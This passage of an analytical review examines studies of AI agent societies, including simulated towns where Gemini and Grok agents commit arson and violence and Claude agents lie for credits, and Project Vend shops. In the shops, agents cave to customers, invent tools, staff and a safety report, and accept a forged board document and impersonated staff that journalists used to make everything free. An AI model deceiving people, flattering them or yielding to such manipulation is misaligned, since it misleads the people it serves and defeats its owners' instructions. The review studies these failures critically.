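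The prompts encouraged some of the crimes. They listed punching and threatening others among the ways to raise an agent's Influence, one of its four needs, in the same passage that called violence criminal. Anchor's role mentioned physical confrontations, and Blackbox's instructed it to take what it could. The description of the arson tool reserved it for agents whose "character is driven to destruction, revenge, or chaos", which reads like a direction to an actor. The crime counts therefore partly measure how readily a model acts out a role it is given. The prompts don't explain the differences between the towns, since Claude's agents received the same ones and hurt nobody. But they do make it hard to predict from 683 crimes how Gemini agents would behave in an office, where they wouldn't have tools for violence.

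Emergence AI, which develops autonomous AI for businesses, studied its own platform and chose the indicators, bands and outcome labels. Its announcement ends by calling for formally verified safety architectures, meaning software proven to block certain actions regardless of the model's output. The company has released its prompts and logs, so outsiders can recheck the votes and the lies, but it hasn't released the simulation engine.

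A second season began on 29 June 2026, according to JDN's interview with Emergence AI's chief executive, *Satya Nitta (CEO d’Emergence AI)* (2026). It keeps the same characters and roles, adds models from Qwen, DeepSeek and Mistral, and subjects the agents to unexpected shocks. The company's GitHub page for the project, *Emergence World*, had earlier announced stronger versions of the original models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and Grok 4.2 with reasoning. The company does not appear to have published any results by early December 2026. The new Grok town could show whether Grok agents still fight and forget to recharge when they reason before acting.

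## A simulated town shared by four models

Ten agents on the same model may behave alike without influencing one another, so a single-model town can't show how much influence they have on each other. For the fifth Emergence World town, Akkil and colleagues kept the same ten characters, prompts and rules but divided the agents among all four models. Three ran on Gemini 3 Flash, three on Grok 4.1 Fast, two on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and two on GPT-5-mini. Each agent's prompt named the model it ran on, but the list of residents didn't include the other agents' models.

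### Three survivors and a divided council

Only three agents were alive after 15 days. Five would have survived if each had fared as its model did alone, since every Claude and Gemini agent survived in its own model's town. Both Claude agents were probably among the three, because they signed a letter welcoming a fourth resident, called Lux. The town had approved the creation of Lux, and its records listed the decision as carried out, but Lux never appeared. The survivors spent several days preparing for the arrival. The whole group falsely believed that Lux was coming, though it was reasonable to trust the official record.

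Agents in the mixed town cast more votes than those in any other town. Their approval rate was close to 55%, and Akkil and colleagues suspect gridlock when the rate falls below that level. DigiconAsia reports that the agents rejected 37% of proposals. The council could still make decisions, however, and added 15 articles to the constitution, compared with 12 in Gemini's town. Agents also transferred credits more than three times as often as in Gemini's town, although wealth was less equal.

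The deaths may have caused some of the rejections, because the same level of disagreement blocks more proposals as a town shrinks. With the 70% threshold, a proposal can pass with three opponents in a town of ten, one in a town of five and none in a town of three. The town must have counted only living agents, since the survivors did pass laws.

The low approval rate isn't strong evidence of independent judgement either. Four models with different leanings will disagree more than ten copies of one model, even if no agent pays attention to the others. The two Claude agents' votes would be more informative. If they approved nearly everything here too, the 98% approval in Claude's town probably came from a general tendency to approve proposals. If they often voted no, the difference must have come from the proposals or the other agents. Akkil and colleagues don't break the votes down by model,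 but they have released the voting records, so someone could check.

In at least one clear case, an agent resisted pressure. When another resident paid it credits for its vote, it returned the credits and publicly refused the deal.

### Two agents behind most of the violations

The table lists each agent's recorded violations.

| Model | Agent | Total | Arsons | Thefts | Violence | Violations as a share of its actions |
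|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | Flora | 114 | 28 | 9 | 77 | 7.8% |
| Gemini | Mira | 102 | 25 | 11 | 66 | 3.1% |
| Gemini | Anchor | 3 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.6% |
| Grok | Blackbox | 9 | 0 | 1 | 8 | 1.4% |
| Grok | Anvil | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.2% |
| Grok | Genome | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| GPT-5-mini | Horizon | 4 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 2.0% |
| GPT-5-mini | Spark | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.1% |
| Claude | Kade | 3 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0.07% |
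| Claude | Lovely | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0% |

Flora and Mira committed 216 of the 237 violations, or 91%. Anchor also ran on Gemini, and its role called for "physical confrontations", but it committed only three. So neither the model nor an aggressive role was enough to make an agent violent.

Press reports, including DigiconAsia's, give a total of 352 crimes for this town, a figure from the announcement by Akkil and colleagues. They do not explain in any of their publications why it differs from the 237 in their paper. The larger figure may include threats, since their GitHub page for the project lists intimidation among the offences tracked. But the 237 seem to include at least one threat, since Kade's single act of "violence" was a threat. The paper also attributes 28 arsons to Flora in one place and 56 in another. The totals are therefore approximate, but the crimes are so unevenly divided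 between agents that a different way of counting would probably not change who the main offenders were.

### The case for normative drift

Akkil and colleagues use "normative drift" to mean a change in how closely an agent follows the rules, caused by the behavior of the agents around it. As their main evidence, they compare the share of each model's actions that broke the rules in the two settings.

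| Model | In its own town | In the mixed town |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 5.3% | 4.2% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 4.6% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.4% | 0.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 0.04% |

Grok's conduct changed by far the most in the mixed town, and it improved. If every model had kept the violation rate from its own town, the mixed town would have had roughly 385 violations instead of 237. The announcement emphasises Claude instead. It reports that Claude agents that were peaceful in their own town took up intimidation and theft when they lived with other models, and suggests that a safe agent can learn unsafe norms from its peers.

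Claude's increase consists of three acts out of 8,168 actions, and Kade committed all three on the tenth day. Flora had burned Kade's home twice and the library twice. Kade threatened Flora, listing the fires, and then stole from it twice. This looks like retaliation against one offender. An agent that had adopted the norms of violent neighbours would probably harm agents that had done nothing to it, or perhaps start fires, and Kade did neither.

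Chance could also account for the difference in Kade's record. In Claude's own town, Kade committed no violations in 1,826 actions, less than half as many as the 4,122 it took in the mixed town. If Kade had the same underlying violation rate in both, and each action carried an independent risk, the probability of a clean record in the Claude town would be

(1 − 3/4,122)^1,826 ≈ 0.26

The three acts were part of one episode, so the true probability is higher. The other nine agents in Claude's town also had clean records, which makes pure chance a less convincing explanation, but none of their homes were burned down.

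The two Claude agents otherwise kept to their own pursuits. On the twelfth day, Lovely published a statistical analysis of 2,110 logged actions, which cited earlier work by Kade and made four predictions with probabilities. Lovely also built a monument to the dead agents. Akkil and colleagues found no verified lies by either Claude agent in the mixed town, compared with 18 in Claude's own town. The difference may be luck, since there were only two agents and lies tended to come in clusters. But on honesty, too, there is no sign that living among badly behaved agents made Claude worse.

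The paper also describes the same ten agents inconsistently. It attributes Grok's improvement to a "low-violation majority", but says the Claude pair lived among a "high-violation majority". The first description is more accurate, because two of the ten agents committed nearly all the violations. A Claude agent that conformed to most of its neighbours would therefore have behaved well.

If misconduct spread in this town, it most likely spread between Flora and Mira, who were partners. Verdict reports that both turned to arson. One may have copied the other, and the order of their fires might help to show this. But both ran on Gemini, whose agents set many fires in a separate town of their own, so their shared model could also explain the arson.

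### Why the crime count stopped rising

Crime in the mixed town rose steeply and then levelled off, whereas in Gemini's town it kept rising to the end. The paper suggests that the behaviour had run its course or that the population had developed some restraint. The announcement gives a simpler explanation, that the curve flattened when seven agents died. If the two Claude agents were among the three survivors, as seems likely, the town had lost most of its offenders, and crime would have fallen even if nobody's conduct had changed.

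Although the town was designed without enforcement, its residents created some of their own and used it to remove at least one offender. According to ThePrint, which quotes The Guardian, other agents were so concerned about the pair's behaviour that they drafted an "agent removal act", and the town then voted to remove Mira. Mira cast the deciding vote against itself. It is more useful to describe this as a group decision to expel an arsonist than as a suicide, which is how press accounts present it.

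Mira's vote isn't good evidence of either conformity or independence. In its diary, Mira called the decision "the only remaining act of agency that preserves coherence", which sounds like a considered choice. But as Rehm's fishery showed, such votes may depend mostly on what an agent has just read.

### Roles, threats and chance

Grok's drop from 4.6% to 0.4% is the best evidence that the other models in a town affect how an agent behaves, but Grok's roles also changed between the two towns. Grok agents filled all ten roles in their own town and only three in the mixed town, where Gemini took over Anchor, who is told to "manufacture productive conflict", and Flora, who is told to destabilise rivals. Grok's rate could therefore have fallen because its agents no longer played the most provocative characters.

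Roles probably don't explain the whole drop. Kade, whose role doesn't mention violence, had a violation rate of 3.6% when it ran on Grok, so misconduct in Grok's town wasn't confined to a few aggressive characters. Akkil and colleagues use the same comparison to argue that violation rates depend on the model. That is a difficulty for normative drift, because the more an agent's conduct depends on its model, the less its neighbours can influence it.

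Agents in the two towns also faced different threats. In Grok's town, retaliation continued until the town died out. An agent that retaliates whenever it is attacked will commit many crimes among nine others like itself and few among calmer neighbours, so its neighbours would affect its behaviour without changing its norms. Protecting agents from attack would prevent retaliation but would not stop an agent from copying misconduct it observes.

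One could separate these explanations by keeping a character's role and model fixed and changing only its neighbours. For example, a Grok Blackbox could live among nine Claude agents in some runs and nine Gemini agents in others. Counting its attacks on residents that had never harmed it would distinguish adopting a norm from taking revenge. It would be simpler to start by comparing Blackbox, Anvil and Genome with their counterparts in the existing Grok logs, since the roles and the model would then match.

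Even a matched comparison would rest on one published run per town. Akkil and colleagues present their observations as illustrations rather than causal claims. They announced another mixed town for the second season, but with newer models, so it won't replicate this one.

### Seventy-nine more runs with Grok agents

*Guardrails Between Agents* (30 November 2026) provides the best evidence of how much one run can mislead. Hyland-Wood and colleagues at the company CoordX rebuilt the town from the released prompts, roles, constitution and logs because the original software isn't public. They ran it 79 times across four studies, registering their hypotheses and methods before each study. All ten agents ran on a newer Grok model without built-in reasoning because the original Grok model had been retired. The towns had 39 tools instead of more than 120 and lasted only two or three simulated days,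 so the researchers made agents lose energy five times as fast.

The rebuilt town reproduced the collapse, but violence did not cause it. In the first two trial runs, every agent died from lack of energy, so the team added paid work. The first study then ran three towns without enforcement, and two lost more than half of their agents. Those two had four crimes in total, while the third had 33 and ended with seven agents alive. One of three towns in which the software blocked every crime also collapsed. Agents often died with credits they could have spent on recharging, as some had in the original town.

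This supports the earlier conclusion that Grok's agents died of neglect, though the faster energy loss made such deaths more likely. The violence is weaker confirmation of the original result, because Hyland-Wood and colleagues adjusted the rules until their town resembled the original. They did this partly by making crime more rewarding, so a fair amount of violence was to be expected.

Runs with identical rules had very different outcomes. In one set of five, the agents committed 2, 13, 33, 89 and 123 crimes in three simulated days. These towns differed only in their random events and the randomness of the model's replies. If the team had run only one of them, it could have reported either a peaceful society or a violent one.

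With that much variation, a tenfold difference between two single runs, such as Grok's, could be due partly or even mostly to chance. Longer runs may vary less, though, and the original runs lasted up to 15 days. Emergence AI could show how stable its violation rates were by publishing its other runs of each town. Hyland-Wood and colleagues write that each town was run only once, which contradicts Emergence AI's account. Other simulations have similar problems. After 9,115 runs with 12 models, Bin Tareaf classified only one finding as robust, that agents form shared conventions, and the rest as exploratory.

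One character, Anchor, committed most of the crimes in the rebuilt towns, with 90% in the second study, 86% in the third and all of them in the fourth. This strengthens the objection about roles. In the second study's towns without enforcement, Anchor's share was 80%. If it had been the same in the original Grok town, the other nine agents would have had a violation rate of about 1%, and giving Anchor to Gemini would explain most of Grok's improvement. Kade's 3.6% suggests that crime was more widespread in that town, which the logs could confirm or refute.

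Anchor's neighbours also provide a small test of whether misconduct spreads by example. They ran on the same model and lived with a persistent offender, yet in those five towns the nine neighbours together committed only about eight crimes per run, against Anchor's 30. A bad example alone wasn't enough to make most of them behave like Anchor, though some of their crimes could have been imitation, and they may have needed more than three days to change.

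Blocking harmful actions before they took effect prevented every crime it was set to prevent. Punishing agents afterwards did not change the main offender's behaviour, and in the third study the typical gap between a punishment and the same agent's next crime was one simulated hour. Hyland-Wood and colleagues designed the enforcement system they tested, so they have a commercial interest in the result on blocking. They have published every run, including those that went against their hypotheses, and the large differences between runs with identical setups do not help promote their product.

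## A shop run by agents that give in to customers

The agents in the simulated towns dealt only with other agents, but in Project Vend an agent dealt with real people who wanted things from it. In 2025, Anthropic, which develops Claude, and Andon Labs, a company that evaluates AI safety, had an agent called Claudius run a shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The shop was a small refrigerator with some baskets on top and an iPad for self-checkout.

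Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes this first phase. Claudius ran on Claude Sonnet 3.7, with instructions to make a profit and a warning that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. It could search the web, keep notes, change prices and email a wholesaler, which was really Andon Labs. Its customers were Anthropic employees, who used Slack, a workplace chat service, to order and haggle.

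### Discounts for nearly everyone

Customers talked Claudius into giving out many discount codes, and it then let other people use them to reduce prices it had already quoted. It gave some goods away, including a bag of chips and a tungsten cube. Tungsten cubes, which are small, very heavy blocks of metal, became popular after one employee asked for one as a joke. Claudius quoted prices for metal cubes without checking what they cost. It caused the steepest drop in the shop's value by buying many of them and selling them at a loss.

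One employee questioned the 25% discount for Anthropic staff, since staff made up 99% of the customers. With that discount, a drink that costs the shop $3 and is priced at $4 earns nothing, and anything with a smaller markup loses money. Claudius replied that the employee had made an excellent point and announced an end to discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

Claudius had accepted the criticism as readily as it accepted requests for discounts, which suggests that it agreed with whoever had spoken last. But it may also have forgotten the decision, because the shop's history was too long to fit in its prompt and it had to rely on notes. Some of its other mistakes had nothing to do with pleasing people. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink that sells online for $15, Claudius only promised to keep the request in mind, even though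 taking the order would have pleased the customer and made a profit.

Claudius did refuse orders for sensitive items and requests for instructions on making harmful substances. Anthropic suspects that training as a helpful assistant made Claudius too willing to grant ordinary requests, but did not test this in the project.

### Pleasing customers by inventing things

The problem appeared in more than one model. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) covers seven vending machines in the offices of AI and related companies, with six models, more than 500 users and just over $14,000 in sales. It calls all the agents "very sycophantic" and reports that none made a meaningful profit.

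In the most extreme case, an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4 held a "happy hour" in which everything cost $1, including a Tesla Cybertruck. It also sold $50 of store credit for $1. One customer asked for 1,000 of these credits, worth $50,000, and the agent let the customer pay the $1,000 bill out of the new credit. Andon Labs counts this as a loss of $49,000. Most of the loss was on paper, because credit costs a shop nothing until someone spends it. The agent later cancelled orders from the happy hour, but only after somebody asked whether the sale was financially viable and it had asked Andon Labs for guidance.

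A customer had also got this agent to put a trust score and a business score in every message, and it seemed to prioritize these scores over profit. It rated the buyer of the credits 10 out of 10 on both while giving the money away. The scores probably had more influence because they appeared in every recent message, while the instruction to make a profit was much further back in the prompt.

Andon Labs found that reminding an agent of its profit goal helped counteract customers' demands. This is useful, but an agent that needs people to keep reminding it of its goal has little autonomy in the sense used here.

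The agents also lied to satisfy customers. A GPT-5 agent falsely claimed to have a tool for filling Amazon shopping carts, and made up the tool's name and inputs when an Andon Labs employee pressed it. An agent built on the small model gpt-oss-20b invented a pricing team and then named its four members. The same model also made up a safety inspection report. According to Andon Labs, practically all the deception it found was of this kind. These agents lied to give people the answer they seemed to want, unlike Claude's agents in Emergence World, which lied to get credits from their neighbours.

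People at most sites tried to trick the agents several times a day, so the customers were not typical. The examples are good evidence that determined customers could exploit these agents, but we can't infer from them how often an ordinary shop would have the same trouble.

### A manager built on the same model

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes the second phase, in which the company upgraded Claudius to Claude Sonnet 4 and later 4.5, and gave it a manager, an agent called Seymour Cash. Seymour Cash set sales targets and received reports over a private Slack channel, and financial decisions needed its approval. Anthropic hoped the manager would stop Claudius from handing out discounts and free goods.

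After Seymour arrived, the number of discounts fell by about 80% and the number of free items by half. Seymour refused more than 100 of Claudius's requests to treat customers leniently, but approved about eight times as many. It also tripled the number of refunds and doubled the number of store credits.

The manager's refusals alone probably don't explain the 80% fall. The manager refused only about one request in nine, so refusals could have caused most of the fall only if nearly all of them concerned discounts. Having to ask may also have discouraged Claudius from offering discounts, which would be a benefit of having a manager. But the model, prompts and tools changed too. For example, Claudius could now always see what it had paid for each item. Anthropic also mentions that employees had begun to tire of pressing for deals. Nobody ran the new Claudius without a manager for comparison.

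The extra refunds may have cancelled out the savings from fewer discounts. A refund loses the shop the whole price of an item, while a 25% discount loses it a quarter. Assuming all items had the same price, cutting discounts by 80% and tripling refunds would lose money overall if the shop had originally given more than one refund for every ten discounts. Anthropic doesn't publish those counts, and some refunds were surely owed to customers whose orders went wrong. Anthropic concludes that the shop may have started making money despite its manager.

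Anthropic attributes Seymour's weaknesses partly to the fact that both agents ran on the same model. A simple calculation shows why this matters. Suppose that each agent, judging alone, would approve a share p of unreasonable requests, and that their mistakes have a correlation of c. Both then approve a share of

p² + c × p × (1 − p)

If p is 50% and the mistakes are independent, adding a manager cuts unreasonable approvals from 50% to 25%. With a correlation of 0.391, which Kohli measured between different models, they fall to about 35%. If the two agents always make the same mistakes, approvals stay at 50% and the manager adds expense without preventing any of them. Two copies of one model probably share more mistakes than two different models do, although separate roles and prompts can make the copies differ.

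The onion contract is a clear example of a shared mistake. An engineer asked for a contract to buy a large amount of onions in January at a price fixed in advance. Seymour called the idea brilliant and proposed terms for 400 pounds at $0.65 a pound. Neither agent noticed that a 1958 American law bans trading in onion futures. Another employee told them about it, and Seymour cancelled the plan.

Andon Labs reports that neither of the shop's two subordinate agents tried to overrule or get around the manager over several months. So the manager had the power to refuse but rarely used it.

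### Conversations through the night

When left alone at night, Seymour and Claudius sometimes stopped discussing business and congratulated each other for hours. Once, Seymour wrote "ETERNAL TRANSCENDENCE INFINITE COMPLETE", and Claudius called this the absolute pinnacle of achievement and repeated it. Anthropic compares these conversations to a "spiritual bliss" state that it had already described in Claude 4 models. It eventually stopped them with firmer prompts.

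Andon Labs saw the same kind of escalation and found that agents were usually more grandiose with each other than with customers. One likely reason is that each agent takes the other's last message as the normal tone and answers slightly more enthusiastically. No customer or supplier interrupts to bring the tone back down. However, when Andon Labs was slow to process refunds, a manager agent also escalated in its private reasoning, writing about a "nuclear payment apocalypse". A second agent may therefore speed up the escalation without being necessary for it. Testing this would require running a single agent alone for equally long, as it would for the drift of opinions in long discussions.

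These conversations are a different failure from approving refunds, but both make a manager less useful as a check. If an agent praises everything its subordinate writes, the subordinate can't tell from the praise whether it is doing well.

### A forged board decision

In November 2025, Anthropic let journalists at the Wall Street Journal test both versions of the shop for about three weeks. Joanna Stern described the results in an article that To Vima republished. The first version, a lone Claudius running on Claude Sonnet 3.7, was strict while only a few people could talk to it. Then nearly 70 journalists joined the channel. One of them, Katherine Long, persuaded it over more than 140 messages that it was a Soviet vending machine from 1962, and it announced a day of free goods. Another cited a made-up company rule and told it to stop charging, and it cut all prices to zero. It also bought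 a PlayStation 5, a live fish and some wine, and gave them away. By then it was more than $1,000 in debt.

The second version ran on Sonnet 4.5 with Seymour in charge. At first, Seymour ended the free promotion and Claudius rejected requests for lower prices. Long then showed Claudius a forged document in which the company's board suspended Seymour's authority to approve decisions and stopped all sales for profit. Claudius passed this on to Seymour. The two agents discussed it, Seymour accepted the decision, and everything was free again.

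A manager can be expected to help more against persistence than against forgery. A customer can wear down an agent over 140 messages, but a manager that never talks to the customer reads only the request. Seymour had no such advantage against the forged document, because it got its information through Claudius and apparently had no other way to ask whether the board existed. Accepting the document arguably came more from failing to check a claim than from wanting to please, since real instructions from a board would have been a good reason to stop charging.

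Anthropic and Andon Labs told Stern that Claudius may have broken down because its context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once) had filled up, making it easier for the model to lose track of its goals. So, as with the first phase, we can't fully separate giving in from forgetting in the newsroom test.

Procedures seem to have helped more than the manager did. Anthropic says one of its most effective changes was requiring Claudius to research an item's price and delivery time before making an offer. Claudius then quoted higher prices and longer waits, but both were more realistic. A customer's charm doesn't change what a supplier charges. Clothius, an agent that designed and ordered custom clothing, was also a more successful colleague than Seymour, partly because its job was clearly separate from Claudius's.

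### A lenient boss in 2026

Andon Labs later opened Andon Market, a shop in San Francisco managed by an agent called Luna. It opened on 1 April 2026, according to Pirate Wires' *The First Human Fired by AI*. Luna hired people to work there, but Andon Labs formally employs them and guarantees their pay, Fortune (2026) reports. Luna's decisions now affect staff as well as customers.

Luna dismissed one worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. Stan (2026), in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*, reports that Luna had forgotten the attendance policy it had written and somebody had to remind it. Another employee told Pirate Wires that the work was "the easiest job I've ever had" and called the boss "a damn near non-entity". Schäfer, in *KI-Geschäft in San Francisco*, reports that the shop was losing money while its staff were content.

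Luna may have tolerated 17 late arrivals out of sycophancy, or because it had forgotten the rule, which would not be giving in. One could test this by showing Luna the policy each time a worker arrived late and seeing whether it still made an exception.

### People, models and experts as sources of advice

Customers strongly influenced these agents. In *Who Do LLMs Trust?*, Bajaj and Tiganj (2026) tested whether models defer to people more than to other models, using Grok-3 Mini, Llama 3.3 70B, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and DeepSeek V3.1. Each model answered 900 yes-or-no questions alone, and again after being told in one sentence that one, three, five or nine others had all given a particular answer. The prompt described the others as friends, domain experts or other language models. The others' answer was right half the time, so it contained no information on average.

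The table shows how often models gave the wrong answer when nine others had all given it.

| Type of question | Nine human experts | Nine other models |
|---|---|---|
| Reading comprehension | 36.5% | 16.0% |
| Reasoning in several steps | 39.0% | 15.5% |
| Moral judgement | 63.9% | 38.7% |

The models got 10% to 12% of the reading questions wrong when they answered alone. Nine other models raised that error rate by only about 5 percentage points, while nine experts raised it by about 25. Friends, who are also human, had almost exactly the same effect as other models, so what mattered was the word "expert" and not whether the source was a person.

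Bajaj and Tiganj could also measure the effect on answer probabilities for Llama. When the others answered a reading question wrongly, nine experts typically multiplied the odds of their wrong answer by about 2,900, compared with 40 for nine models and 10 for nine friends.

In a second experiment, a person and another model gave the tested model conflicting answers. The tested model changed only 4% to 13% of the answers it had given alone, whether the prompt called the person an expert or a friend. Between 81% and 95% of the changes moved toward the person when the prompt said "expert", but only 28% to 40% did when it said "friend", so most changes in the friend case favoured the other model.

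The study had no condition with an expert AI system, so it can't show whether a human expert has more influence than an equally qualified machine. Other evidence suggests that the answer depends on how models are asked. *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts* (2026) found that older models such as GPT-3.5 Turbo rated human experts as more trustworthy than algorithms, but more often chose the algorithm when they had to bet on one or the other. Even when predicting heart disease, the task where this preference was weakest, they chose the algorithm 52.8% of the time and the person 34.6%. Soffer and colleagues likewise found that models followed wrong human majorities less than wrong AI majorities.

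Models thus don't seem to defer to people in general. The customers in Project Vend also talked to the agent directly and could keep asking, whereas in Bajaj and Tiganj's prompts the user only mentions a friend's opinion. Perhaps an agent gives in mostly to whoever it is answering, human or not. Park's team noticed something similar in Smallville, where agents were too agreeable with one another. The agent planning the Valentine's Day party rarely refused other agents' suggestions, even when they didn't suit her character, and gradually took on their interests. Having agents haggle with Claudius in the same words as human customers would test this explanation directly.

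### How readily assistants side with their users

The best measurements of sycophancy toward users come from chatbots giving personal advice. In the final version of their study, published in *Science* in March 2026, Cheng and colleagues found that models affirmed users' actions 49% more than people did, compared with about 50% in the earlier version. The 49% seems to mean percentage points. On general advice questions, people endorsed the user's action 39% of the time, and the models' average difference from that baseline was 48, which would put their own rate at about 87% if the differences are in percentage points.

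The models also sided with the user in 51% of Reddit forum posts where readers had judged the writer to be in the wrong. The human rate is zero because Cheng and colleagues selected posts that people had condemned. A fair judge that occasionally misread a story would also side with some of these writers, but misreadings could hardly account for half of the cases.

Sycophancy affected the users' judgement too. In one experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. Those who had a sycophantic version felt about 25% more in the right, and were about 10% less willing to apologise or make amends, than those who had a version that didn't flatter them. They also rated its answers more highly and were keener to use it again. The newsroom reacted similarly. Stern writes that morale soared while profits collapsed. A developer that relies on users' ratings to find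 sycophancy may therefore miss it.

The models in the study date from the time of GPT-4o, several generations ago, so the percentages may be quite different for assistants in late 2026.

### Where service ends

Agents are often meant to defer to people. A good shop gives some refunds, and a good assistant doesn't overrule its user on matters of taste. In Anthropic's *Project Deal*, Claude agents bargained over employees' belongings. One participant asked for an agent that negotiated like an exasperated cowboy down on his luck, and Claude agreed enthusiastically. That was good service, since people may reasonably decide how their own agent talks.

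A customer doesn't have the same authority over a shop's prices. Claudius worked for the shop's owners, who had told it to make a profit. A discount was good service if it helped do that, for example by keeping a regular customer or making up for a late delivery, but it was sycophantic if Claudius gave it only because the customer wanted it. The same distinction applies to statements. An agent may apologise warmly for not having a safety report, but it shouldn't invent one.

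This suggests testing agents by keeping the facts of a request fixed and varying the pressure. An agent that refuses a discount at first but grants it after the twentieth message, with no new reason, has given in to persistence, while one that refunds a spoiled sandwich on the first request has probably just done its job. None of the Project Vend reports includes such a comparison.

Agents that deferred less to everyone would also be harder to correct. Seymour dropped the onion contract as soon as someone mentioned the law, and Andon Labs saw no agent refuse maintenance or a shutdown. A more stubborn shopkeeper might have kept its prices up but also ignored its owners. The agents needed a reliable way to know who was entitled to decide what. At one point, their Slack connection showed them only users' display names, and customers copied an Andon Labs employee's profile and persuaded an agent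 to sell MacBooks for $5 each. No order went out, because a person still had to approve every purchase.

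## Social networks whose users are agents

An agent on a social network doesn't have to satisfy a customer or win a vote, and it can ignore everything other agents post. Two social networks for agents have run long enough for researchers to study: Chirper.ai, which launched in April 2023, and Moltbook, which opened in January 2026. Most of the evidence comes from the agents' posts, which don't show what each agent would have written without reading the others. Researchers therefore need other ways to tell whether agents influenced each other or were already similar.

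### Influence and similarity on Chirper.ai

Chirper.ai works much like X, except that language models write all the posts. A person creates an agent by writing a short description of its personality, called a backstory, and the platform then runs the agent automatically. At each step the agent picks an action, such as posting, replying, following another agent or looking up trending topics, and it keeps a memory of its past actions. *Are you in a Masquerade?* (2023) reports that the agents ran on ChatGPT in mid-2023, while *Gender Dynamics and Homophily in a Social Network of LLM Agents* (2026) describes them as running on a pool of different models over the year from May 2023.

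In *An Empirical Study of Collective Behaviors and Social Dynamics*, Hashemi and Macy (2026) analysed about 7 million English posts by 32,000 of these agents over a year. They converted each post into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, averaged the lists for each agent, and compared agents by the cosine of the angle between their averages. The cosine is 1 when two agents write about the same things and near 0 when their posts are unrelated. Agents in the same community of followers were 1.22 times as similar as agents from different communities.

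Agents could resemble those they follow because they have become more like them, which is influence, or because they follow agents that already resemble them, which sociologists call homophily. Hashemi and Macy used timing to distinguish the two.

1. They measured similarity when one agent began to follow another, before the connection could have had any effect. Agents were already 1.91 times as likely to follow similar agents, so homophily was present.
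2. They then compared connections of different ages. If homophily were the whole explanation, similarity should stay where it started. It rose about sixfold in a year.
3. They repeated the second step with 4,805 agents that had no backstory, and found the same rise. Related backstories therefore can't explain it.

This method is sensible, but the rise has other possible causes. Agents can unfollow each other, so the oldest connections may be between agents that were similar to begin with. More importantly, all agents may have drifted toward a common style, whether or not they were connected. Over time, posts moved away from the agents' backstories and became easier for an automatic detector to recognise as machine-written. Hashemi and Macy attribute this to agents reinforcing one another's style, but a change in the platform's models could have had the same effect. Comparing connected pairs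 with unconnected pairs of the same age would help to settle this, but their main analysis follows only connected pairs.

The sixfold increase also sounds larger than it is, because cosine similarity can't exceed 1, so the average must have started at about 0.17 or less.

In another test, Hashemi and Macy trained a model to predict whether an agent leaned liberal or conservative. Its score (F1, out of 100) was 64.2 with the agent's backstory alone and 69.2 when it also had the posts and opinions of the agent's neighbours. The neighbours' posts and opinions therefore contain some information that the backstory doesn't, though homophily could also produce this improvement. They describe their work as "descriptive rather than causal".

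### Toxicity, politics and a prompt that asks about harm

About 31% of the agents wrote at least one post that Google's Perspective tool rated as toxic. The table shows how strongly agents and people connect with others of their own kind. A value of 1 means that they connect only within their group, and 0 means that the groups mix at random.

| Groups compared | Agents | People |
|---|---|---|
| At least one toxic post, or none | 0.064 | 0.125 to 0.150 |
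| At least four toxic posts, or none | 0.100 | 0.200 to 0.228 |
| Liberal or conservative | 0.13 | 0.58 |

Toxic agents thus clustered together less than toxic people do. But Hashemi and Macy's four political measures split evenly on whether agents sort themselves by politics more or less than people do. Liberal agents also outnumbered conservative ones by 7,185 to 943, which seems to reflect a leaning already in the models. Conservative posts were more often toxic, but GPT-4o mini assigned the political labels, so this comparison depends partly on what that model classifies as conservative.

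Hashemi and Macy propose a remedy called Chain of Social Thought, an extra step in the prompt that asks the agent to consider what harm a post might do. They asked 500 agents with a history of toxic posts whether they would share one of those posts again, and agents that received the extra step were 43% less willing. This measures what the agents said they would do, and a question that mentions harm also hints at the desired answer, which an agent could learn to give while posting as before.

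### Moltbook's first eight months

Moltbook resembles Reddit. Agents post, comment and vote in communities called submolts, and people are only supposed to watch. The agents run on a program called OpenClaw, which prompts each one every few hours to read the site and decide whether to write anything. An agent's owner describes its personality in a file.

The site opened on 27 or 28 January 2026 (accounts differ), and more than 150,000 agents had registered within three days. They debated their own consciousness, and some founded a crustacean-themed religion called Crustafarianism. Elon Musk called the site "the very early stages of the singularity".

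*Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (De Marzo, Marin and Garcia, 2026) covers 4.2 million posts and 19.6 million comments by about 185,000 active agents on Moltbook up to 6 October 2026, when the network was still running but had become quieter. *MoltNet* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) counts about 148,000 agents and just over a million posts by the end of February. Together, the two datasets imply about 32,000 posts a day in the first month and 14,000 a day afterwards. These estimates are rough, partly because the longer collection missed about 15% of new posts from June onward.

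As on human forums, a few agents and posts attract most of the activity, and interest in a post fades with time. De Marzo, Marin and Garcia attribute such patterns to agents following majorities and favouring popular content. They may be right, but a site that displays popular posts more prominently would produce similar inequality even if its agents ignored the majority.

Votes behave differently from those on Reddit, where upvotes grow roughly in proportion to the size of a discussion. On Moltbook, the average number of upvotes grows as

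(number of comments)^0.79

so a discussion with ten times as many comments gets only about 6.2 times as many upvotes. De Marzo, Marin and Garcia tested four explanations, including hidden downvotes and the author's standing, and rejected all of them.

Downvotes made up 0.31% of 13.5 million votes. That is closer to unanimous approval than the council in Claude's simulated town came, and it is just as hard to interpret. An agent that dislikes a post can move on without recording its disapproval.

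### Convergence, feedback and leaders

Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, tested for influence more directly, using 290,251 posts up to 8 February. The average content of a day's posts settled within days, but individual posts stayed as varied as before. Agents were as likely to move away from the average as toward it.

To see whether agents respond to feedback, they took ten consecutive posts by an agent, picked out the three with the best scores and the three with the worst, and looked at the agent's next ten posts. They calculated

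progress = (increase in distance from the worst posts) − (increase in distance from the best posts)

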